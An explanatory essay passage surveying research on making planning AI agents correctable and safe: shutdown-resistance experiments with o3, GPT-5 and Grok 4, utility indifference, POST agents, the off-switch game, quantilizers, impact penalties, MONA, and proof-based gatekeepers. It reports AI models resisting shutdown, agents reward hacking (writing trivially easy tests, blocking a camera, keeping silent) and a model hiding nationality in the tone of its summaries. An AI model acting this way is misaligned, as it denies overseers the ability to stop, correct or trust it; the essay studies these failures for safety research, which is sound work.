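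An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Schlatter and colleagues told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others, its rate fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. These results suggest that an unfinished task can be enough to produce resistance, and that clear instructions can usually remove it. Thorstad adds that no model in the experiment was doing anything dangerous, so the results don't show how models would behave when much more was at stake.

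### A cost that its owner can't change either

LeCun's plan to add terms later is hard to reconcile with his 2022 paper, which requires the intrinsic cost to be "not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". The rule would prevent a burglar from reprogramming the robot, but it would also prevent the owner from doing so. If the engineers left her friendships out of the cost, or gave a term the wrong shape, nobody could correct the mistake in that robot.

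People could still influence the agent through the configurator, which sets the weights of the fixed terms in the intrinsic cost. Suppose these terms measure time, damage to the vase and battery charge. The owner could use the configurator to make the robot slower and more careful, or to switch its task from cups to plates. She couldn't make it protect her friendships, because no weighting of these terms measures them.

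The configurator is a learned module, and if it treats the owner's request as one input among many, she may not get the weights she asked for. A configurator that always does as she asks would also let anyone who can imitate her reduce the weight on a safety term to almost zero.

People could also try to change the robot's objective by retraining its critic, since LeCun wants the critic to learn social norms. But a critic that accurately predicted future intrinsic cost would not account for friendships. If people trained it to account for them, the robot would have one learned standard and one fixed standard, which might conflict.

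Developers could instead prevent the agent's learning from changing its intrinsic cost, but let authorised people edit it. That seems the more sensible reading of LeCun's aim. People could then correct the cost, though the planner might again have a reason to prevent a correction it foresees. If the cost is immutable, the only complete remedy for a bad term is to switch the robot off and replace it, so a working off switch becomes even more important.

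### Paying for shutdown

Nate Soares and colleagues gave the problem its usual name, corrigibility, in a 2015 paper. In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible agent:

1. tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. doesn't manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as an off switch, if they break;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as it changes.

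An early proposal, utility indifference, comes from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. The agent receives a payment in its objective when people switch it off, equal to what it would have gained by continuing. If the robot gets 10 for shutdown as well as for finishing, then

Leave the switch alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10

Disable the switch: 10 − 1 = 9

The robot now leaves the switch alone. The program only adds a number to the score; it doesn't give the robot money or anything else in the world.

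The robot's best choice depends on the size of the payment. With a payment of 6, leaving the switch alone would be worth 8.8, so the robot would disable it. With a payment of 15, the robot would do best to press the switch itself. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case from earlier work by Martin and colleagues. Their agent receives a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where the reward is zero, so it shuts itself down as soon as it can.

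A planner that adds up penalties can easily have the same problem. Suppose the cup-carrying robot gets a penalty of 1 for each second until the cup arrives, and its program stops counting when the robot is off. Carrying the cup along route A gives a total of 10 and switching off immediately gives 0, so the robot switches itself off. If the program instead keeps counting for a full minute, switching off immediately gives 60, and the robot has a reason to resist shutdown. The robot would be indifferent at the start only if the program gave shutdown a penalty of exactly 10.

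The right reward for shutting down also changes as the task proceeds, so the program has to keep predicting what the robot would have achieved if it had kept running. If the critic estimates this value at 15 but the planner's search finds 10, the reward will be too high and the planner will favor shutdown.

Even a perfectly set compensating reward gives the robot no reason to keep the switch working. Suppose the switch breaks and repairing it would reduce the robot's reward from 10 to 9. The robot would leave it broken. Indifference also doesn't require the robot to tell its owner that the switch is broken, or to make any agents it creates obedient.

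### An agent with no preference about when it stops

An agent is indifferent to shutdown only if it values shutting down and continuing exactly equally. Elliott Thornley calls this a knife edge in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), because an agent that values continuing slightly more has a reason to resist shutdown, and one that values it slightly less has a reason to seek shutdown.

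Thornley's solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences. For example, someone with incomplete preferences might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always take mint with chips over plain mint. Giving each flavour a score can't represent this, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would need a higher score than plain mint.

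Thornley wants an agent to have preferences between possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. Each possible life, or "trajectory", runs from the present until shutdown. He calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

His main example is an agent that makes paperclips, but it works just as well with a robot that clears cups. If the robot resists shutdown, it has time to clear one fewer cup, but it is more likely to stay on for a second step.

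| | Off after one step | Off after two steps | Expected number of cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 cup (probability 0.9) | 3 cups (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 cups (probability 0.1) | 2 cups (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of cups cleared resists shutdown. But whichever step is its last, it clears one more cup if it has allowed shutdown than if it has resisted. A robot with no preference between shorter and longer runs therefore has no reason to give up a cup for a better chance of running longer. Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and some further conditions never resists when resisting would leave it worse off for every run length. The proof doesn't cover cases where the agent loses nothing by resisting.

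Under stronger conditions, the agent acts as if it couldn't affect the probability of shutdown at each moment. A developer could build this into a planner by scoring every plan with the same fixed probabilities of stopping after each step. If each column has a probability of one half, allowing shutdown scores 2 and resisting scores 1. The world model would still have to correctly predict how many cups the robot clears in each case.

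Thornley's proposal covers shutdown but not changes of objective. Suppose the owner wants to switch the robot from clearing cups to clearing plates and leave it running for the same number of hours. The robot runs equally long with or without the change, so POST allows it to prefer clearing cups and to lock the door to prevent the change.

The proposal has passed some early tests. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents in small grid worlds, giving them lower rewards for repeatedly choosing to run for the same length of time before shutdown. The agents learned to vary the length at random and to pursue their goal well whichever length they chose. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* later reported that, in situations outside their training, such agents were also significantly less likely to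 give something up to influence when they were shut down.

Thorstad objects that training agents to choose randomly between shorter and longer lives makes them less useful, because a longer life often allows more useful work. In one of his examples, an agent has two steps in which to collect coins but can gain three more steps by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained to choose randomly takes the longer life only some of the time, even if the extra steps are worth a thousand coins.

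How much this matters depends on the job. For a household robot, losing a day of work is much less serious than losing the ability to switch it off. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make agents that always do what people want and to make agents that are reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

### Putting obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025) argues in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no single reward function meets all the conditions for corrigibility across a certain set of worlds. In these worlds, shutdown brings zero reward forever, some disasters bring positive reward, and the agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward. A planner that scores plans by its present objective should not favor the rewiring, but it would still score shutdown lower than continuing.

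Nayebi therefore divides the objective into five terms and ranks them:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Preserve people's access to the off switch.
3. Make only true statements.
4. Avoid side effects that are hard to reverse.
5. Do the task.

The total is a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for violating a higher-weighted term. Suppose the first term has a weight of 110 and the task a weight of 1. Acting without approval changes the first term from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 220. If the task term always lies between −10 and 10, disobeying can raise the total by at most 20 through better task performance.

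This resembles LeCun's sum of task cost and guardrails, but adds conditions on the weights. In LeCun's design, those conditions would have little effect if the configurator could change the weights, so developers would have to prevent it from doing so.

The second term penalises the agent for disabling the switch, which fills part of the gap in utility indifference. But Nayebi's formula penalises any change in the predicted probability that the switch works, including an improvement. Repairing a broken switch raises that probability from 0 to 1, so it incurs the same penalty as breaking a working one. Penalising only decreases would remove this problem, but the agent would still have no reason to make repairs unless it were rewarded for increases.

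In Nayebi's one-step model, every optimal agent waits for approval. He also proves that small errors in learned terms lead to only a small probability of failure, provided the error is limited in every possible history. That is a strong assumption when a planner searches for the rare cases where a learned score is wrong.

The extension to many steps is much weaker. Nayebi's theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weight of all the terms. The smallest margin is at most the weight of the fourth term, and the combined weight is more than four times that. These conditions can all hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must value each step less than a ninth as much as the one before. The limit on the probability of failure then becomes more than nine times looser with each added step. The guarantee therefore provides little assurance about a robot that plans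 even a few steps ahead.

Nayebi also shows that corrigibility does not guarantee benefit, since an agent that always obeys can do harm if people approve the wrong actions. An agent that refuses correction can also happen to do good. His proof that the five terms benefit people assumes that the person switches the agent off whenever the evidence suggests its action would be worse than shutdown.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

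Russell and his colleagues take a different approach. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share an objective, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts out uncertain and learns from what the person does. A planner could do this by assigning a probability p_i to each candidate cost J_i and minimising the expected cost:

J = p_1 × J_1 + p_2 × J_2 + …

If the owner moves a vase out of the robot's path, the robot should assign a higher probability to objectives that penalize damage to vases.

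Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell applied this idea to shutdown in a 2017 paper, "The Off-Switch Game". The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Suppose it thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

Act immediately: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switch off: 0

Defer to a person who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

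The robot defers to the person because the person will stop the action if it is bad. This makes the off switch useful to the robot, so it needs no reward for being shut down.

People do make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

In this example, a robot can act immediately or defer to a person, who wrongly allows or blocks the action with probability e. A good action is worth 10, a bad one is worth −10, and a blocked one is worth 0. If the robot is 60% confident that the action is good, acting immediately is worth 2 and deferring is worth 6 − 10e, so it defers only if e is below 0.4. If it is 99% confident, acting immediately is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it defers only if e is below 0.01. The robot defers as long as it expects the person to be wrong less often than it expects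 to be wrong itself.

Thorstad thinks this reasoning weakens the usual arguments that agents will resist shutdown. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when he asks. An agent that cares about what people want should treat an urgent shutdown request as evidence that something is badly wrong, and it may also object to ignoring the request in itself. He grants that people who argue that shutdown is a problem could answer by showing that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

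The amount of evidence in a request depends on what the agent already believes. Suppose the robot is 99% confident in its action, and a person who errs 5% of the time tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, its confidence falls to about 84%:

(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84

Acting is still worth about 6.8 and stopping is worth 0, so the robot ignores the order if it can.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent of this kind values correction only as a source of information. Once it expects to learn nothing more from people, it has no reason to let them stop it.

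This can do harm only if the agent's final beliefs are wrong, which can happen when the designers' list of candidate costs leaves out what the owner really wants. More evidence can then make the agent confident in the wrong cost. For example, if every candidate concerns cups, plates and vases, the robot may explain the owner's attempts to stop it as mistakes about cups, because none of the candidates involves her friends.

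Russell argues that a well-designed machine should not become so confident. Designers should start it with a very wide range of possible preferences and avoid ruling out any that might be true. People's preferences are complicated and change over time, so some uncertainty should remain. Obedience is also not always desirable if the machine really does know better than the person at the switch. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't stop in the middle of a motorway because a toddler has pressed a button.

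The motorway example is a good reason not to demand unconditional obedience, but an owner can't tell from a robot's refusal whether the robot is right or confidently wrong. Deference under uncertainty seems most useful while the robot is still learning, and least reliable when its model of people is badly wrong. A separate off switch that the robot can't reach would still be valuable.

Nayebi cites work by Garber and colleagues on a version of the game in which the person and the agent each observe only part of the situation. In this version, giving the person more information, or the agent less, can make the agent less willing to defer, because the person also learns something from the agent's decision to defer.

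For a long time, assistance games were too hard to solve except in very small examples. Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues made considerable progress in "AssistanceZero" (2025). They built an assistance game in the block-building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible structures the player has in mind. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the player's actions and the rewards, and searches through possible actions while accounting for its uncertainty about the goal. It performed better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning, and people who worked with it needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings.

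This shows that a planner can work with an objective it has to infer, in a setting far larger than the off-switch game. But Laidlaw and colleagues only measured how much the assistant helped people build. They did not test whether it would let people switch it off when it was confident but wrong about what they wanted to build.

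## Does weaker search or checking plans first make a flawed objective safe?

If the robot's owner accepts that her objective will always have gaps, she could limit the planner's search so that it finds fewer plans that exploit them. Or she could have another program or a person check each plan before the robot carries it out.

The simplest way to limit the search is to stop it early. On the Wall task, stopping after 11 rounds worked best, but Tian and colleagues knew this only because they could test every plan in a simulator. Other limits come with a guarantee.

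### Choosing at random among good human plans

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as plans weighted by how likely a person is to carry them out. It ranks these plans by its objective, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random.

Suppose one of the 10,000 routes a careful person might take breaks the vase. With q = 0.01, the robot keeps the 100 routes that score best on its objective and picks one at random. If a flaw in the objective puts the bad route among these, the robot has a 1% chance of picking it. A planner that always took the best-scoring route might pick it every time.

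The general bound follows in the same way. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution, and let h(a) be the plan's harm, which can't be negative. Discarding all but the best fraction q makes each remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as before, so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × [D(a_1) × h(a_1) + D(a_2) × h(a_2) + …]

The sum in brackets is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If that is 0.0001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01.

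The bound holds no matter why the ranking is wrong, so it covers errors in both the world model and the objective. If people walk into the sofa on one trip in 10,000, the quantilizer does so on at most one trip in 100, even if the model ranks every such route first. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that Mishra and colleagues independently developed the same method in 2017 for planning with a learned world model.

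Making the agent safer reduces its performance. Suppose the times people take to carry the cup are normally distributed, with a mean of 16 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and their expected harm is again 0.0001.

| q | Robot's average time | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 16.0 seconds | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 seconds | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 10.7 seconds | 0.01 |
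| 0.001 | 9.3 seconds | 0.1 |

Somebody has to choose the threshold q, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when an agent could safely adjust such a threshold itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation in general as too restrictive, because it limits the agent's planning everywhere, including where the objective is fine.

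The cross-entropy method also keeps only its best samples, but it starts from random movements instead of trusted plans and repeats the selection many times. It can produce a plan that no person would choose, so the bound doesn't apply.

Taylor's guarantee also requires that the effects missing from the objective can't be hugely beneficial. Suppose the missing effects are worth 100 to the owner on half of people's routes and −100 on the other half. They average zero, so the trusted distribution looks harmless, but the quantilizer might select only from the bad half. Carey proves that if the missing effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

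In Carey's experiments, quantilizers learned three simulated tasks from recordings of people. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but its proxy was how far it leaned forward. Agents trained to optimise the proxies scored well on them but did the real tasks badly. The quantilizers did better than these agents on all three tasks. However, only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task was clearly better than plain imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, so most of the benefit came from staying close to the recordings.

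The bound weakens quickly if the agent makes a fresh choice at every step. Suppose that breaking the vase takes three careless movements in a row and that a person makes each with probability 0.01, so a person breaks the vase once in a million trips. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make all three movements on every trip. Over n steps, the factor 1/q in the bound becomes (1/q)^n. Replanning therefore weakens the guarantee, even though it helps the robot recover from errors. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

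If the robot instead samples one plan for the whole day, the factor stays at 1/q per day, but harm still accumulates. At an expected harm of 0.01 a day, the total after 100 days is 1, compared with 0.01 for a person over the same period.

### When the trusted plans come from an imitation

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, then asks where trusted distributions come from. They would probably come from a model trained to imitate people, so the quantilizer's bound would depend on how much harm the imitation would do. A careful person may never throw the vase, but a limited number of recordings can't establish that, so the model may give throwing it a small probability. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, quantilization could lead the robot to throw the vase once in 100 trips.

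Developers of language models use a related limit. While they train a model to earn reward, they penalise its distance from an imitation of human text, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over actions a of π(a) × log[π(a) / β(a)]

Here π(a) is the agent's probability of action a, and β(a) is the imitation's. The divergence is large if the agent often does things the imitation would rarely do, and infinite if the agent ever does something the imitation would never do.

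Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty for departing from an imitator of human behaviour may not restrain a very capable agent. In a situation without precedent, a good imitator has to assign some probability to many things a person might do, especially those that are simple to describe, such as "from now on, do whatever earns the most reward". If a program needs 20 extra bits to express that switch, an ideal imitator gives it a probability of at least about 1 in 2^20, or one in a million. Making the switch adds about 14 to the KL divergence (20 × log 2), and the agent can then maximise reward with almost no further increase.

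More recordings barely help. As they accumulate, the simplest event without precedent becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that no computer can run.

They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The KL divergence for a whole conversation was capped at 10 in some runs and 20 in others. The agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment program scored an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence.

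A divergence of 10 roughly corresponds to behaviour that the imitation would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5 judged Mixtral's own teaching better than the agent's in 85% of comparisons with the lower limit and 89% with the higher one. The experiment shows an agent amplifying a simple behaviour that its imitation of people failed to rule out, but not that the best-scoring behaviour is generally simple, which the full argument also depends on.

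One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give throwing the vase probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0, the imitator uses 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the person is among those considered, an agent that stays close to the pessimistic imitator stays at least as close to the person.

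The agent would have to interrupt people, though less often as it learned. It would also miss some superhuman plans because they look inhuman. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator well for a large model.

### Penalties for changing too much

An impact penalty lets the robot choose unusual plans but makes it pay for large changes to the world. In attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), the agent has a list of extra goals that it never actually pursues. The penalty measures how much an action changes what the agent could achieve on each of them:

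penalty = |V_1(after the action) − V_1(after doing nothing)| + |V_2(after the action) − V_2(after doing nothing)| + …

V_i is the best score the agent could still get on extra goal i. Suppose the robot could score 10, 8 and 6 on three extra goals if it stood still, and the first goal requires an intact vase. Breaking the vase changes the scores to 0, 8 and 6, so the penalty is 10. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty adds 5 to the original 10 for route A, which breaks the vase. The planner chooses route B because its total of 14 is lower than route A's 15.

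The owner doesn't need to know which goals involve the vase. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents in small gridworlds avoided side effects even when the extra goals were random.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses in what the robot could achieve later. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which applies the method to supervising AI systems, explains that this reduces the incentive to preserve particular abilities. If someone is about to switch the robot off, disabling the switch would produce a large gain, so the penalty discourages it.

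Relative reachability, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. A state that takes N steps to reach has a reachability of γ^N, so with γ = 0.9, a state five steps away scores 0.59. Breaking a vase reduces the reachability of every state with that vase intact to zero.

Both methods need a baseline, and the gridworld experiments on relative reachability showed that a poorly chosen one can give the agent bad incentives. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed in that world. Comparing each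 action with doing nothing from that moment on avoided both problems.

That baseline has a loophole too. Suppose the robot turns on the tap to rinse a cup. The penalty is small because the robot could still turn the tap off. If it then walks away, each step is compared with standing still while the water runs. Standing still would also flood the kitchen, so each step away adds almost nothing to the penalty. Developers can reduce this problem by comparing longer predicted futures, but then they rely more on the world model.

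The method assumes that changes people would mind also change what the agent could achieve on its extra goals. But the owner's friendships, for example, could fade without affecting any of those goals. The method also counts useful changes as impact, which makes the agent less capable. If the weight on impact is too high, the robot leaves the cups where they are.

### Human approval of each step

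Many harmful plans work only because an early step prepares a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to remove the incentive for such plans by training agents to look only one step ahead. In Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, the name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. A human or AI overseer judges how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, and the agent chooses the action with the highest sum:

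immediate reward + overseer's approval

The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance. The overseer's approval must not depend on how things turn out.

Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so that a poor program would pass. MONA produced lower measured scores but better programs, according to separate tests.

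In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described identical finances as a "very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh applicant and as leaving "very little disposable income" for an English one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

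The third experiment was a gridworld in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera and then earned the reward twice. Each block added 1 to the reward and each step subtracted 0.01, so blocking the camera increased the total even if it took 90 extra steps. The MONA agent didn't learn to do this, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and no approval.

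MONA's protection depends heavily on how the overseer forms its approval. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model completed each task and the result determined the approval, and the hidden signals came back. The critic in LeCun's design also learns from results, in this case the costs that followed past states, so a planner that looks one step ahead and adds the critic's estimate would not have MONA's protection. To get it, developers would have to replace the critic with forecasts by people, or by a model trained on such forecasts.

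V-JEPA 2-AC comes fairly close to this arrangement, though not by design. It plans one step ahead towards intermediate goal images that people chose because they expected them to help.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that work in a single step. Hanging a towel over the camera lowers the household robot's cost immediately, so only strong disapproval from the overseer would deter it. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. Developers therefore need steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be very small for a highly capable agent.

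An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this limitation, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still detect and correct.

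### Proving that a plan is safe

The safety filters discussed earlier estimate danger with trained networks, which can be wrong. David Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger evidence. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they describe systems with three parts:

- The *world model* describes how the agent's surroundings respond to what it does. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where possible, exaggerate the range of what could happen.
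- The *safety specification* states the property the system must have, such as a limit on the probability of breaking the vase.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a comparable quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose that in the world model each step moves the robot between 2.5 and 3.5 decimetres, and the vase is 15 decimetres away. In four steps the robot moves at most 14 decimetres, so the verifier can prove that it won't reach the vase. The proof covers every combination of step lengths, including those that nobody would have thought to test.

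A planner can't find an exception to a correct proof, however hard it searches. This is an advantage over a learned guardrail, whose errors a search can find. But the proof applies only to the model. If the real floor is slippery and the robot slides 1.5 times as far as the model predicts, it may travel 21 decimetres and break the vase.

The checker therefore needs its own world model and specification, and the original objective was unsafe because these are hard to get right. They are somewhat easier to get right for a checker, though. Its specification only has to describe what must not happen, not how much everything else is worth. Its world model can be coarse, because it only has to put outer limits on the robot's movement, not predict it accurately. And if people build this model separately from the planner's, the two are less likely to share mistakes.

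These advantages are greatest for harms that people can define physically. Nobody has specified what counts as neglecting a friendship, so a verifier would approve the robot's errands one by one. A more capable planner would also be better at finding plans that are safe in the verifier's model but harmful in the world.

A cautious verifier also rejects some good plans. If the vase were 13 decimetres away, the verifier would reject the four steps, although the robot would normally travel only 12.

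Proofs are especially hard to get for learned models such as LeWorldModel, whose 192 numbers have no labels. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version, and measure the error between the two so that a verifier can account for it. Accurate prediction alone can't replace these proofs. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that errors in perception, memory, evaluation or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

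### Allowing for several possible worlds

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, considers what a checker can guarantee if it doesn't know which world model is right. The checker keeps a list of theories about the world, updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule, and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm.

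Suppose the checker has two theories about the hall, that the floor is normal and that it is slippery, and each starts with a probability of 0.5. Route A breaks the vase with probability 0.001 if the floor is normal and 0.5 if it is slippery. Misleading evidence can lower the true theory's probability, but with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory never falls below δ times its starting probability. For δ = 0.1, this means it stays at or above 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 with probability at least 0.9.

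If the evidence has reduced the slippery theory's probability to 0.06, the checker still can't dismiss the theory and must assume that the risk could be 0.5. Once the probability has fallen to 0.01, the checker can dismiss the theory and lower its upper bound on the risk to 0.001. Cohen and colleagues' imitator is cautious in the same way, since the most pessimistic plausible theory determines the answer.

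A weaker bound keeps all the theories on the list. For each one, the checker multiplies its present probability by the risk it predicts, and then takes the largest result:

true risk ≤ largest [P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true)] / (δ × starting probability of the true theory)

With the slippery theory at 0.01, this gives (0.01 × 0.5) / 0.05 = 0.1, which is much less informative than 0.001 but still a valid limit.

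Both bounds hold at every moment and for every action the agent might propose, so they would still hold for an action a planner found by searching for weaknesses in the checker. The calibrated filters in the maze experiment had no such guarantee, because their calibration used random actions.

But the true theory has to be on the list. If no theory allows for a slippery floor, the checker can be confident and wrong, like an assistance-game robot that has no candidate objective involving friends. A longer list makes this mistake less likely but makes the checker more cautious. With a million equally likely theories and δ = 0.1, the checker can't dismiss a theory until its probability falls below one in ten million. Until then, a single theory that predicts harm is enough to block an action.

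The guarantee also assumes exact Bayesian calculation, which is impossible for a rich set of theories. A neural network would have to approximate it, and a planner could exploit the approximation's errors. People also have to define "harm" so that each theory can predict it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system of this general kind, called Scientist AI, which would try to understand the world but have no goals in it. It could help researchers directly and serve as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the danger of each proposed action. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it.

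A system with no goals has no reason to resist shutdown, which is a considerable advantage. But when such a system guards an agent, the agent still has goals and still searches for plans. Safety then also depends on how accurate the guard's estimates are for the plans the agent prefers.

### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to build such a checker has been a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally wanted to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical domain.

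The programme changed direction before it reached that test. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he had cancelled the main machine-learning phase because ordinary AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities that phase was meant to develop.

Ammann, his successor, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it she moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also says that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and has dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems.

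By late 2026, the programme was still building its open-source tools. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those supply chains operate, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. A new funding round opened in September, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. None of this work yet tests whether a gatekeeper can make a planning agent safe.

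The shift to software makes technical sense because programmers define exactly what each instruction does, so a proof about code depends on fewer assumptions about the world than a proof about a kitchen. An earlier American programme showed that software mathematically proven correct could withstand sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with people on board. Ammann lists robots in human environments among possible later applications. She also expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully themselves.

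### Asking people about imagined plans

A person can also judge plans without writing a specification. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) introduced a method called ReQueST, which uses a world model to ask about behaviour that hasn't happened yet:

1. Train a world model on recordings.
2. Use it to generate imagined behaviour that would reveal the most about what the user wants. Some examples score very well or very badly on the current objective, and others are new or hard to score.
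3. Ask the user to rate these examples.
4. Train the objective on the ratings, and repeat.

If the robot's objective wrongly favoured breaking the vase, the owner would see an imagined robot breaking it and could give that a bad score without any real vase being broken. In simulated tests on handwritten digits, navigation and car racing, ReQueST needed fewer ratings than earlier methods and exposed flaws in the objective before the agent acted.

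Those tests used simulated users. In 2022 Rahtz and colleagues tried the method with human contractors in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collected objects. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

The method assumes that people can recognise a bad plan when they see it, which becomes harder as plans grow longer and more technical. It also assumes that the imagined behaviour is realistic. ReQueST can search for more informative but less realistic examples, and the best balance between informativeness and realism varied from task to task.

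An owner could also review each plan before the robot carries it out. That would catch some flaws that earlier ratings missed, but V-JEPA 2-AC plans again after every action, so she would have to approve 18 plans to move one cup. She would also see only what the world model predicts, which can look like success even when the plan will fail, as on the Wall task.
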